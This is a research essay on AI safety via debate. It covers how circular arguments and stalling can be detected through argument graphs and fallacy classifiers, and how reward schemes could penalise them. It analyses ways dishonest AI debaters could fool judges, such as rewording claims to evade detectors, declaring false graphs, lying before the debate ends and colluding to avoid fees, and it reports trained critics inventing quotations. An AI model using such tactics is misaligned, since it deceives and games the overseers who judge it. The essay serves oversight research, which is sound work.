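Judges can also settle because a bad argument has convinced them. If every judge accepts each step of the patch argument, their votes may stop changing as soon as the circle is complete. Adaptive stopping would then end the debate before the opponent could point out that the argument was circular. An attack loop could instead keep the debate running to its limit. If the judges in the two-logs example tend to agree with whoever spoke last, their votes will keep changing even though neither side has anything new to say.

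Adaptive stopping saves time by dropping Irving and colleagues' rule that the judge can't end a debate early. A protocol could keep most of the rule's benefit by allowing the losing debater one more objection before the debate ends, and continuing if that objection changes any votes.

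## Can a debate in ordinary language be turned into a graph that formal tests can read?

A similarity score can show that a claim has come back, but not whether the debater used it as a reason. To find that out, a judge needs a graph of which claims support or attack which, and the formal tests described so far all assume that somebody has already drawn one. *Argument mining* is the field that tries to extract such graphs from text. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) describes it as an interface between raw text and structured reasoning. To check a debate for circles, software would have to do five things:

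1. Split the speeches into separate claims.
2. Decide which claims are the same claim in different words, and merge them.
3. Supply the premises that debaters left unstated.
4. Label each pair of claims as support, attack or neither.
5. Search the graph for loops.

### The search is cheap

A program can find loops by starting at any claim and following the arrows. It marks each claim as open when it arrives there, and as closed once it has followed every arrow leading out. An arrow that leads to an open claim completes a loop. The program doesn't search closed claims again, so it examines each claim and each arrow only once. A graph with 1,000 claims and 5,000 arrows therefore takes about 6,000 steps, which a computer can finish in a fraction of a second.

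A graph may contain an enormous number of overlapping loops, so it is better to report groups of claims that can all reach one another than to list every loop. A program can find these groups quickly and then check whether each one has any outside support, such as the independent audit in the patch example.

Language models are a poor choice for this last step. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) gave four open models sets of statements about one another's truth. For instance, A says B is true, B says C is false, and C says A is false but B is true. The references form a circle, but there is exactly one consistent answer, in which A and B are true and C is false. The models wrongly called such circular sets inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than matched versions with the same answer but no circle. These were fairly small, older models, and statements about truth differ from reasons,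 but a model judge might make a similar mistake about a harmless circle.

### Two rewordings of the patch example

The original argument defends the patch by citing its tests, the tests by citing the model that wrote them, and the model by citing the patch. Suppose the debater instead ends with "The model is reliable, because installing this update won't harm anything." The argument is still circular, because "installing this update won't harm anything" means the same as "the patch is safe". Software that doesn't treat these as one claim will draw a chain of four claims with no loop. The argument will then look better than a plain assertion, because it seems to rest on a new reason.

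In another version, the same model wrote both the patch and its tests. The debater again ends by saying that the model is reliable because "the patch is safe", but explains that a scan found no malicious code in it. At the start of the debate, "safe" meant that the patch wouldn't crash the servers. The debater uses the absence of malicious code as evidence that the model is reliable, and the model's reliability as evidence that the patch won't cause crashes. The argument may be weak, but it isn't circular. Software that merges the two uses of "the patch is safe" into one claim will still report a circle.

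A single mistake about a link can do the same damage.

| Mistake | What the debater argued | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missed merge | A circle that ends in new words | A chain resting on a new reason |
| Wrong merge | A chain resting on a scan | A circle |
| Missed link | The original circle | A chain whose first claim has no support |
| Extra link | The audit went well, so the tests are adequate | The audit and the tests supporting each other |

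A program can easily add an extra link by mistaking explanation for support. For example, a debater might cite a good audit as evidence that the tests are adequate. The adequacy of the tests would also explain the good audit. If the program records both relations as support, the two claims form a loop, though the debater argued in only one direction.

### Splitting and merging claims

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that covers almost the whole process. The system prompts OpenAI models to list the claims in a text, merge them, find the main conclusion, and work backwards to whatever supports or attacks it. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, it identified the main conclusion 92.5% of the time and scored 75.7 out of 100 on F1 for finding the individual claims. F1 falls both when a system misses items and when it invents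 them.

On student essays, the system scored only 33 for finding claims, compared with 85 for an earlier system trained for the task. That test required the exact boundaries of each passage, which is stricter than a judge needs. The graphs also varied considerably when Pirozelli and colleagues ran the system again, which is a more relevant worry because a debater could be accused of circularity in one run and cleared in the next.

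Merging is riskier for a circle check because one decision can open or close the whole loop. Lai's comparisons with human labels showed that similarity scores handle this decision poorly. *Argument Collapse* (2026) has more careful rules for comparing two arguments on the same question. A shared topic is never enough to count as overlap. Different framings of one position count as equivalent, but arguments for and against a proposition never do. These rules would stop software from merging a claim with its rebuttal.

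The rules also have a category for arguments that share a central claim but add different details, and it isn't obvious how a circle check should treat these. Suppose a debater says the patch is safe because it is safe on old servers, where failures are most likely. The narrower claim is a legitimate reason for the broader one, but merging the two would produce a claim that supports itself. If the debater later defends the narrower claim by saying the patch is safe everywhere, the argument is circular, and the software can detect this only if it has kept the two claims separate.

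Merging can also hide a circle. The system by Pirozelli and colleagues merges paraphrases as well as claims that form a single line of reasoning. This makes a diagram easier to read, but in the patch example it could reduce all three claims to one point with no arrows.

Formal logic gives an exact standard for when two arguments are the same. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) treats them as equivalent when their premises are logically equivalent and their conclusions are too. But someone must first translate the sentences into formulas and decide whether "safe" becomes one symbol or two. In the version with the scan, that decision determines whether the argument is circular.

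### Premises that nobody stated

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an *enthymeme*. "The tests are adequate because the vendor's own model wrote them" relies on the unstated premise that the vendor's model is reliable. If the debater's only reason for believing this is that the patch is safe, the circle includes a claim that appears nowhere in the transcript.

Language models can easily suggest missing premises. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) used a DeepSeek model to generate one, two or three intermediate steps between a premise and a claim, then translated the results into logic. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, use a similar combination of language model and logic to determine whether one statement entails or contradicts another. Such a check can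 show that an added premise would complete an argument, but not that the debater had it in mind.

The enthymeme study also used the same technique to generate premises that left the claim unsupported or contradicted it. A judge could likewise add very different premises that both fit a debater's text. Adding "the vendor's model is reliable because its patches are safe" makes the debater's argument circular, while adding "the vendor's model is reliable because independent auditors have checked its work" gives it independent support.

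Even a small change in wording can change a debater's claim. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which the intended premise is that a particular medicine reduces cold symptoms, but the reconstructed premise is that all medicines do. The opponent could easily refute the broader claim, which the debater never made.

Pirozelli and colleagues had two people rate the premises their system added, and the average rating was 2.86 out of 3. This is encouraging for short textbook arguments, but the raters judged whether the premises were adequate, missing or redundant, and an AI debater could still deny having relied on them.

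### Support, attack or neither

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) explains that labelling is hard because the right label can depend on context, implicit premises and subtle differences between supporting a claim, attacking it and doing neither. Several recent studies measured how well models assign these labels.

Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, labelled 2,407 pairs of statements from student essays. Whenever the first model was unsure about a pair, their system had two models debate it briefly. This worked best when the models debated only 14% of the pairs, and debating all of them lowered the score. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, used 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues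 (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, asked models to reconstruct whole graphs from online debates and from the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*.

| Study | Material | Best result for links | Could the graph contain a circle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirozelli and colleagues | Textbook arguments | 80.6% accuracy | No. The system avoids circles or merges them into one point. |
| Baba and Chudziak | Student essays | F1 of 0.63 for support and 0.43 for attack | Only within a paragraph |
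| Cunningham and colleagues | Parliamentary debates | 74% accuracy | No. Speeches can link only to earlier ones. |
| Sanayei and colleagues | Online debates, about 13 arguments each | F1 of 0.71 | No. All the graphs were free of loops. |

These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Baba and Chudziak's score for attacks is also unreliable because they had only 42 examples. The last column matters more here. None of these studies measured how often software finds a circular argument, and most of them excluded circles by design. Pirozelli and colleagues explain that a premise supported by its own conclusion would lack independent justification. Excluding circles is sensible for good arguments, but a judge looking for bad ones would have to allow them in the graph.

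Cunningham and colleagues let a speech support only what came before it. This convenient rule can hide a circular argument, because the restated claim that the patch is safe becomes a new point at the end of the chain. The circle would appear only if that point were later merged with the opening claim. Their paper leaves the matching of similar arguments between a debate and its summary to future work.

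Long debates are harder to turn into graphs. The best F1 that Sanayei and colleagues recorded was 0.71 on the act of the play with 11 arguments and 0.56 on the act with 39. A long circle is therefore harder to detect than a short one, because it contains more links for the software to miss and probably comes from a longer debate, where the software misses more of them.

### How errors add up around a circle

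Suppose a debater argues in a circle of five claims, and software identifies each support link correctly 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding all five links is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The software must also recognise repeated claims, because each claim appears once as a reason and once as the point being defended, and the debater could word it differently each time.

| Chance that each decision is right | Five links | Five links and one merge | Five links and five merges |
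|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 74% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 94% | 90% |

The independence assumption is probably wrong. If the software makes most of its mistakes in a few confusing debates, it will find complete circles in the other debates more often than these figures suggest. On the other hand, a debater could learn during training which wordings the software misreads and use them at every step.

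Errors also create loops. A debate with 50 claims has 2,450 ordered pairs, since A may support B without B supporting A. If software wrongly marks support in 2% of them, it adds about 49 false arrows. Again assuming independence, these would form about 1.2 loops of five steps or fewer on average, even if no claim really supported another. Real links make this worse, because a single false arrow from the end of a chain of real links to its beginning closes a loop. A loop in an automatically drawn graph is therefore a reason to reread the passages involved, but not yet evidence against the debater.

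### Asking a model to spot the fallacy

A judge could skip the graph and ask a model whether a passage is circular. Researchers have tested models on labelled fallacies for years, using collections such as LOGIC (2022) and MAFALDA (2024). Circular reasoning seems to be one of the easier fallacies for models to identify. In *Beyond Logical Forms*, Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) tested six models on LOGIC, which has 13 classes of fallacy, and the models identified circular reasoning more accurately than any other class. The best overall accuracy was 74%.

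However, LOGIC's examples are short and come mostly from educational quizzes, so a whole circular argument usually fits into a sentence or two. The collection also contains no legitimate arguments, so a model only has to identify which fallacy an argument contains, not decide whether it contains one. Equivocation, in which a word changes meaning during an argument, was much harder to identify, and GPT-4.1-mini identified none of the examples. Software needs to notice such changes to avoid the wrong merge in the version with the scan.

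Recognising a type of argument is different from recognising that it is faulty. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, trained a classifier on comments about news articles. It wrongly flagged 16.6% of the original legitimate comments as fallacious. They then had a model write legitimate arguments that followed the same patterns as fallacies, such as citing a real climate scientist where the fallacy would cite a talk-show host. The classifier flagged 58.9% of these. The gap was smaller for Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 24.1% of the original comments and 37.6% of the new arguments.

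Singh and colleagues' eight types of fallacy don't include circular reasoning, but detectors of circular reasoning could easily have the same problem. The audited version of the patch argument returns to its opening claim but also has independent support, so a detector that has learned to look for a returning claim would wrongly flag it as circular. Singh and colleagues found hardly any suitable test cases in existing collections. Only 3 of the 183 legitimate items they sampled used the same pattern as a fallacy.

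Extended reasoning may not help models detect fallacies. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) found that models without it were often better at telling whether a sentence contained a fallacy, probably because they read less into the sentence. Reasoning models tended to be better at naming the type of fallacy.

It may be more important for a judge to resist a circular argument than to name it. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions they could answer correctly, checked that they rejected a false answer, and then presented up to three fallacious arguments for it. Llama-3.1-405B avoided the false answer 93% of the time when the arguments were circular, but only 29% when they used equivocation. For GPT-4, the figures were 89% and 80%. These models are old, and the test favours them because a circular argument adds little support to a claim the model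 has already rejected, whereas judges in AI debates often don't have the answer in advance.

### Scoring arguments instead of searching for loops

Some argumentation semantics give each argument a score instead of accepting or rejecting it. Support raises the score and attacks lower it, by an amount that depends on the strength of the supporting or attacking argument. Sanayei and colleagues used one of these, QuAD, to rank the arguments in each debate. They then gave four language models the text without the graph and asked them to rank the same arguments. On the online debates, the average rank correlation between the models' rankings and QuAD's was 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.46 when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

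The models relied partly on the order of the conversation. When Sanayei and colleagues rearranged the arguments without changing which ones supported or attacked which, Llama 3's correlation on the online debates fell from 0.45 to 0.34 with the same kind of prompt. This suggests that models may struggle to detect circles, in which the crucial link runs from a late claim to one made much earlier. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some language models rated whole speeches much as individual people did, but a judge can do that without tracing every reason back to its source.

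A perfect graph would not make such scores safe for judging circular arguments. Cunningham and colleagues use a related method, DF-QuAD. For an argument with one supporter and no attackers, the formula is:

score = starting score + (1 − starting score) × supporter's score

If the three claims in the patch example each started with a score of 0.5 and formed an ordinary chain, the claim about the model would stay at 0.5, the claim about the tests would rise to 0.75, and the claim about the patch would reach 0.875. In the circle, each claim raises the next one's score, and the increase eventually feeds back into its own. With each round of calculation, all three scores rise to 0.75, then 0.875, then 0.9375, and so on towards 1, the highest possible score. The same happens in any unchallenged circle with starting scores above zero.

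QuAD avoids this because it is defined only for graphs without loops. Cunningham and colleagues allow loops in graphs of debate summaries and repeat the calculation until the scores almost stop changing. This may do little harm for their purpose, which is to check whether a summary reflects the balance of a debate. But a judge who used the scores to pick a winner would need to find the loops first and count only the support that comes from outside them.

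### What better models could settle

Most of these studies used models that are at least one generation old, and stronger ones should split speeches, recognise paraphrases and follow long chains more accurately. The argument-reconstruction study compared 13 leading models and found that the more expensive ones generally did better. A good model could recognise "installing this update won't harm anything" as a paraphrase of the opening claim.

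Other mistakes may come from the text rather than the model. When Cunningham and colleagues asked experts in European politics to label pairs of arguments, the experts agreed only 76.6% of the time. Some of this disagreement may be carelessness, but some comes from texts that support more than one reading. A better model can mark both readings as possible, but it can't determine which one the speaker meant if the speaker gave no clue.

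The same is true of a premise that a debater left out, and of a repeated claim that might be a reason or just a summary. In the version with the scan, suppose the debater never mentions the scan and only repeats that "the patch is safe". Whether the argument is circular then depends on what the debater would say if asked, so software should mark the link as uncertain and ask the debater about it.

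### Letting debaters draw their own graphs

From the start, a protocol could ask debaters to number their claims, define important words, list the earlier claims that each one relies on, and say when they are repeating themselves. A program could then search for loops without interpreting any text. It would read a short list for each claim instead of judging 2,450 pairs of claims in a 50-claim debate. Providing this information is easier for an AI system than for a person, and the tool by Bowers and colleagues already helps people write arguments as formal rules.

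Declarations would also deal with many of the ambiguities. In the version with the scan, the debater would list "contains no malicious code" and "won't crash the servers" as separate claims, and couldn't later switch between them without contradicting the record.

A dishonest debater can declare a false graph. It could give a repeated claim a new number, leave out the link that completes a circle, or add a link from an impressive but irrelevant audit.

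To expose a repeated claim, the opponent could ask the debater for a situation in which one claim is true and the other false. In the version with the scan, the honest debater can easily give one, since a patch without malicious code can still crash a server. A debater who insists that "the patch is safe" and "installing this update won't harm anything" are different claims would find this hard. That debater might invent a trivial difference, but would then have to support the new claim without relying on the old one. The opponent could also cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater, as in the experiments by Barnes and colleagues.

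A dishonest debater gains less by leaving out a link than it may seem. If the debater doesn't say why the model is reliable, the circle disappears from the graph, but the claim about the model now has no support. The declaration makes the missing support visible, so a judge can refuse to accept the claim, though a careless judge may still overlook the problem.

The irrelevant audit is the most serious problem. Under the formal tests, the circle counts as harmless once one arrow enters it from outside, and a program can't determine whether the audit is relevant to the patch. Someone has to read the audit to find out. The opponent has a reason to do so, but will need room in the debate to explain what is wrong with the link.

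The debaters' graphs would also leave out the judge's reasons. The argument about Monday and Tuesday contains no loop, even if the debater declares it honestly, because any circle lies in the judge's reasons for accepting that only two days were possible. The protocol could detect such a circle only if judges had to declare their reasons too.

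## Could a reward punish circling and stalling without punishing the honest side?

A judge who suspects a circular argument can reread the transcript or question the debater. In training, that suspicion has to be converted into a numerical change in reward, and debaters will learn to do whatever increases their reward. Some of the most direct discussion of this problem is in the comments on *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020), which proposed an alternative to debate.

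In market making, one model predicts what a person will eventually think about a question. A second model, the adversary, shows the person whatever argument will move their opinion furthest from the prediction. This repeats until the predictions stop changing. The prediction acts like the price in a betting market, and the adversary like a trader who profits by moving it. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the same idea to language models that trade as they present evidence.

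In the comments, Hubinger suggested letting the adversary quote the first model's predictions as evidence. A person who can add only two numbers at a time could then check the sum of a long list. The adversary would quote the model's totals for the two halves, and the person would add them. This works because each quoted total is for a shorter list, so the reasoning eventually reaches single numbers.

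A commenter pointed out that other questions have no such order. The adversary could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by quoting the model's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend "2 + 5 = 8" by quoting its prediction that 8 − 5 = 2. Each false equation follows from the other. If the equations were long enough, a person might be able to check the step from one to the other but not either equation on its own.

The same fault can affect iterated amplification, a training method based on a person who can pass sub-questions to copies of themselves. The commenter imagined a chain of three people. The first has to find 100 + 100 and asks the second for 2 × 100. The second asks the third for 100 + 100. The third has nobody left to ask and says 150, and the other two repeat this answer. A longer chain gives the same answer if people keep alternating between these two questions, because nobody can see that an earlier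 person asked the same thing.

Debaters can see the earlier questions, so an opponent can point out the circle. Debate loses this advantage when the circle is longer than the transcript. The commenter hoped that such a debate would end in a stalemate, that short debates could settle most important questions, or that a debater could win by saying early that there wasn't enough time to decide. The last hope seems weak, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long but honest argument.

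### Paying to pursue a claim

Another commenter proposed deducting part of a debater's score each time they narrow the debate to a sub-claim. A debater who kept taking deductions to pursue claims that never led to a settled point would lose.

A reward that punishes circling and stalling might also penalize the honest debater. If a dishonest debater argues in a circle, the honest one has to follow the argument all the way round to expose it, and loses points at each step.

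The reply was that judges should not trust a disputed claim by default. The honest debater can reject the circular claim and give a different answer without taking a penalty. If the dishonest debater doesn't accept a penalty to defend the claim, the judge has no reason to believe it. If the dishonest debater does accept one, the argument still never reaches anything the judge can check. An honest debater with a good argument can accept the penalty because that argument does reach something checkable. The commenter expected endless regress to fail in the same way. An answer supported only by an endless chain of arguments would lose to one with finite support and draw with one that had no support.

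This fits Barnes and colleagues' instructions to judges, who could treat a claim as true if both debaters accepted it. Their 2019 rules had no payments, but OpenAI's researchers later added *recursion payments* to stop a dishonest debater from returning to the same question each time its turn came to choose. After each round, both debaters say whether they will pay a small amount to continue. If only one will, that debater chooses the next sub-claim. If both will, one is picked at random to choose, and if neither will, the debate ends.

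In a discussion under *How should AI debate be judged?* (Demski, 2020), Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, said that when no time remains, a judge should accept "X because Y and Z" only if Y, Z and the link to X are all self-evident. Otherwise the judge should stay uncertain about X and every claim that depends on it, so a circular argument achieves little. Christiano also said that under newer rules, debaters would return to the original claim after settling a sub-claim, and anyone who had made an untenable claim would eventually be penalized for it.

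### A circle longer than the transcript

An invented game shows what a per-step penalty can and can't do. A debater defends a disputed claim and loses 1 point for each further step of support, in a debate limited to five steps. The debater earns 10 points only for reaching something the judge can check.

| Argument | What five steps would show | Defender's score if the judge distrusts disputed claims | What happens if the judge trusts claims until someone refutes them |
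|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, reaching an audit after three steps | The audit | 10 − 3 = 7 | The claim stands |
| A circle of three claims | The circle | −5 | The claim falls if the opponent pays 3 points to expose the circle |
| A circle of eight claims | Five different reasons | −5 | The claim stands, even if the opponent pays 5 points |
| Honest, reaching an audit after eight steps | Five different reasons | −5 | The claim stands |

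With a distrustful judge, neither circle earns anything, and nobody has to detect the circling. A debater who foresees this won't pay and will score 0. But the last two rows are identical, because nobody can tell a long circle from a long honest argument in five steps. The designer must either reject both or accept both.

Raising the limit to eight steps gives the two debaters different scores. The honest one now gets 10 − 8 = 2, and the circular one gets −8. An honest argument of 12 steps would still not be worth making, whatever the limit, because the penalty of 12 would exceed the prize of 10.

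A smaller fee allows longer arguments but makes trying to fool the judge more worthwhile. Suppose a judge who has seen five steps of a circular argument accepts the claim with probability q. The debater gains on average if 10q exceeds the total fee. With a fee of 1 point per step, the debater would have to fool the judge more than half the time. With a fee of 0.1, more than 5% of the time would be enough, so a low fee needs a very sceptical judge.

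The fee's effect also depends on whether training rewards a debater's own score or the difference between the two scores. Suppose an honest argument needs five steps and both debaters are willing to pay the fee each time, but only one, chosen at random, pays it and picks the next step. The dishonest debater always picks something irrelevant, so the honest debater has to be chosen all five times to finish within the limit, which has a probability of 1 in 32. Each debater pays 2.5 points on average, so the fees lower both debaters' own scores but cancel out on average in the difference.

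If each debater is rewarded only for its own score, the dishonest debater has lost 2.5 points by stalling and gained nothing, so it should learn to stop. But if the reward is the difference between the scores, the two payments cancel out on average, so stalling carries no penalty and usually denies the honest debater the prize. Recursion payments may therefore require a game that is not zero-sum, which causes other problems.

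### Points for each rebuttal

A known time limit also encourages last-minute claims. Demski noted that debaters can say something indefensible on the final turn because nobody can answer it, and on the turn before that, they can say something that takes two turns to refute. He suggested ending the debate at random instead. If each turn has a 10% chance of being the last, a debater expects nine more turns on average, however long the debate has already lasted. Christiano suggested keeping the known limit and having judges trust an unchallenged statement less when less time remained to challenge it.

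*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (Demski, 2020) builds the random ending into a scoring scheme. The judge scores every turn as if it were the last word. A debater who convincingly rebuts the previous argument gets 1 point, and the debater who made that argument loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0.

In Demski's example, a person has found $100 and asks what to do with it. The first AI system recommends a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends donuts for colleagues. This convinces the judge, so the second system gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. This also convinces the judge, and the second system concedes, so both finish with −1.

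The unequal scores are meant to make a beaten debater concede. Suppose a debater replies to a rebuttal with a convincing lie and gains 1 point. The debate then ends with probability p. If it continues, the opponent refutes the lie with probability r, and the debater loses L points. The average gain from lying is:

1 − (1 − p) × r × L

Conceding gains 0, so the lie pays whenever this is positive. Here are some results when p is 10%.

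| Chance that the opponent refutes the lie | Average gain if a refuted debater loses 1 point | Average gain if a refuted debater loses 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| 80% | +0.28 | −0.44 |
| 100% | +0.10 | −0.80 |

If a refuted lie loses 1 point, lying raises a debater's expected score even against an opponent who refutes every lie, because the debate might end first. If it loses 2 points, lying raises the expected score only when r, the chance that the opponent refutes the lie if the debate continues, is below 1 / (2 × (1 − p)), where p is the chance that the debate ends first. That threshold is about 56% here, so the scheme works only if the opponent catches most lies. Debates must also usually continue, because with p above 50% lying would always raise the expected score.

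In the two-logs example, this scoring would stop the attack loop but might not find the right answer. One debater cites log A, and the other replies that log B shows log A to be corrupt. The first debater could cite log A against log B and gain 1 point, but would probably lose 2 when the opponent replied again. If the first debater expects that reply, conceding is better, so whoever attacked first wins, whichever log is sound.

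An honest debater may also stay silent about a lie. Suppose an honest rebuttal has a 60% chance of convincing the judge, which earns 1 point, and a 35% chance of losing 2 points to a dishonest reply. The rebuttal then averages 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 points, so conceding to the liar is better. Demski estimates that the scheme favours honesty only if a convincing lie is more than twice as hard to produce as a convincing refutation. Some convincing lies are easier to produce than others, so this condition might hold for most questions and fail for a few.

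Penalties are easier to add under Demski's scheme than in a zero-sum debate. In a zero-sum debate, one side usually has to defend a worse answer, and the honest side needs a capable opponent to practise against. A strong penalty for lying or arguing in circles could leave that opponent with nothing useful to say. Under Demski's scheme, both debaters can be honest, so a designer could penalise every lie. But two honest debaters would concede almost at once, so they would get little practice at answering dishonest objections.

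After a discussion with the researcher Rohin Shah, Demski withdrew much of the case for the scheme, conceding in an added note that the essay gave little reason to prefer scoring that was not zero-sum. Demski had wanted to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever. But if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell an honest debate from a dishonest one under any scoring. If such replies eventually run out, an honest debater can get the last word in a long enough zero-sum debate. Shah also pointed out that under Demski's scoring, the first debater could lie and the second could concede to avoid losing points.

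### Why not make both sides lose?

A simpler way to discourage endless debates would be to penalise both debaters when the judge can't decide. Demski's essay quotes an objection from the researcher Vojtěch Kovařík. In Kovařík's example, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Kovařík says the debater will speak up if confusion means a draw, but not if it means both sides lose.

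To see why, suppose that a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and that the debater wins half the time if it doesn't mention the flaw. If it does mention the flaw, the judge follows the explanation in 90% of debates, and the debater wins 55% of those. By mentioning the flaw, the debater therefore wins 49.5% of all debates, loses 40.5% and confuses the judge in the other 10%.

| Choice | Average score if confusion means a draw | Average score if confusion means both lose |
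|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Point out the flaw | +0.09 | −0.01 |

The penalty meant to punish stalling has silenced an honest critic. This would damage debate where it is most needed, because the most important flaws in an expert's argument may well be hard to explain.

Kovařík argues more broadly that any departure from a strict contest gives debaters a shared interest in keeping their total reward high, which they can do by not pointing out each other's mistakes. Recursion payments also create this interest, because two debaters who agree not to pursue any point avoid the fees. A fee that is small compared with the prize keeps the interest small, but it also does less to deter stalling.

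Declaring a draw when the judge is confused avoids Kovařík's problem, but a debater who is certain to lose can then gain a whole point by confusing the judge. A designer who can't tell deliberate confusion from a difficult explanation must accept one of these problems.

### When a fine changes behaviour

Another approach is to deduct points only from the debater that seems to be circling or stalling. Suppose that a win is worth 1 point and that a circular argument raises a debater's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, which adds 0.10 points on average. Suppose also that software flags 70% of circular arguments and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones, and that each flag deducts 0.25 points. The circular debater then loses 0.175 points on average and an honest one loses 0.05. This difference of 0.125 points is more than the 0.10 gained by circling, so a debater scores higher on average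 by arguing honestly, even with the false alarms.

This works only if the debater doesn't learn to evade the software. If better wording reduced the share of circular arguments flagged from 70% to 50%, the difference would fall to 0.075 and the debater would again gain by arguing in circles. A larger fine would remove that gain until the debater learned to avoid more flags. Once the software flagged circular and honest arguments equally often, no fine could discourage one more than the other.

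False alarms do more harm when they fall mainly on one kind of honest move. Suppose a debater receives a reward of 1 for winning and loses 0.25 for each flag. A direct rebuttal raises an honest debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but the software flags it 30 percentage points more often than a turn that ignores the opponent. On average, the rebuttal adds 0.05 to the debater's reward through extra wins and subtracts 0.075 through extra flags, so the debater would learn to stop answering the opponent. A designer should therefore check which honest moves a signal flags, as well as how many.

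### Four signals a designer could use

A reward could use at least four signals, drawn from definitions and measurements in philosophy, logic and language-model research. Nobody seems to have tested any of them in debate training, so the weaknesses in this table are predictions.

| Signal | How a trained debater could game it | Whom a false alarm hurts |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty for claims that resemble earlier ones | Reword the claim, or add new but irrelevant ones to lower the average | A debater who answers the opponent directly |
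| A penalty for moves that fail Prakken's relevance test, which asks whether a move changes who is winning | Keep asking "why?", or mislabel which move a reply answers | A debater who corrects an earlier mistake or raises two objections at once |
| A bonus for a finite min-max number, which shows that a defence ends in unattacked arguments | Add claims that the opponent has no room to attack | A debater with good evidence but no independent way to answer an attack on it |
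| A loss for the side with the burden of proof if the debate ends unsettled | Use up time when the other side has the burden | A debater whose honest argument is too long |

A debater can also exploit the similarity penalty if it compares each claim with everything both sides have said. The patch's defender could open by saying that critics will mention a server crash, that the crash had another cause, and that the tests' author has made mistakes before. The software would then penalise the opponent for repetition when they raised these points properly. Comparing each debater's claims only with their own earlier ones would prevent this and protect most rebuttals, but it would still penalise an honest debater for repeating a question that the opponent had ignored. The designer could exempt unanswered questions, but then someone would have to decide what counted as an answer.

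The relevance test permits endless questioning, so it would need something like a recursion payment. The questioner could lose a point for each "why?" and get it back if the defender had no answer. This would penalize an opponent who questioned well-supported claims out of habit. But a defender with an endless regress always has another answer, so an honest questioner would never get a refund. The judge could refund the points if the chain hit the limit without reaching anything checkable, but this would also reward someone who questioned a long honest argument until time ran out.

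A bonus for min-max numbers should depend only on whether the number is finite. If lower numbers earned more, debaters would learn to assert things without giving reasons, because an unattacked bare assertion gets the number 1 and gives the opponent less to attack. The opponent could also exploit the bonus by attacking everything, since a single attack can make a number infinite if nobody has outside evidence to answer it. Penalizing attacks that the defender refutes would discourage this, but it would also make honest critics more cautious.

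Default losses are the simplest of the four because they don't require anyone to detect a circle or draw a graph. Prover-estimator debate already gives the estimator the benefit of the doubt in a similar way. A designer could reduce the incentive to waste time by giving each debater a separate word budget, like the two clocks in a chess game, so that stalling would use up only the staller's own words. This would help against long digressions but do little against short questions that need long answers, since a proper answer to a one-word "why?" may take a hundred words.

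Two of these signals also need debaters to write in a structured form, which could make their answers worse. Kenton and colleagues trained a model, without a critic, to write its solutions in numbered steps of limited length. Its accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary training and then fell quickly. They suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics. The experiment was not a debate, and other formats may work better, but a designer should measure any loss of accuracy before adding a relevance test or a graph to the reward.

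### What happened when training penalised length

Excess length is the only related fault that debate training has penalised. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words. They told the models the limit and deducted a penalty proportional to the number of words over it. The solver's original solution had no word limit.

With this penalty, debate training reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on new problems, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with debate, but later declined without a critic. These figures show the combined effect of debate and the word limit. The evidence for the limit itself comes from the early runs without one, in which the critic won almost every problem.

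The word limit controlled length but not other ways of influencing the judge. At 150 words, critics used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, though the solver's accuracy remained stable. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations from the solution and falsely said that the solver had misread the question. In debates with a rebuttal, the solver responded with capital letters and accusations. A penalty on repetition could similarly push debaters to invent new claims, which would be worse than repeating old ones.

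The reward also encouraged the critics to concede less. Early in training they often admitted that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did. Rewarding honest concessions would require a way to tell when conceding was right.

No published experiment seems to have trained debaters with a penalty for repetition. The nearest evidence is Lai's instruction to include something new in every turn, which clearly improved ratings in English but not in Chinese. But the effect of an instruction is a weak guide to the effect of a reward. Kenton and colleagues' critics did not follow an instruction to confirm correct solutions because the reward favoured attacking them, and a model rewarded for saying something new has much more incentive to exploit the wording than a model only told to do so.

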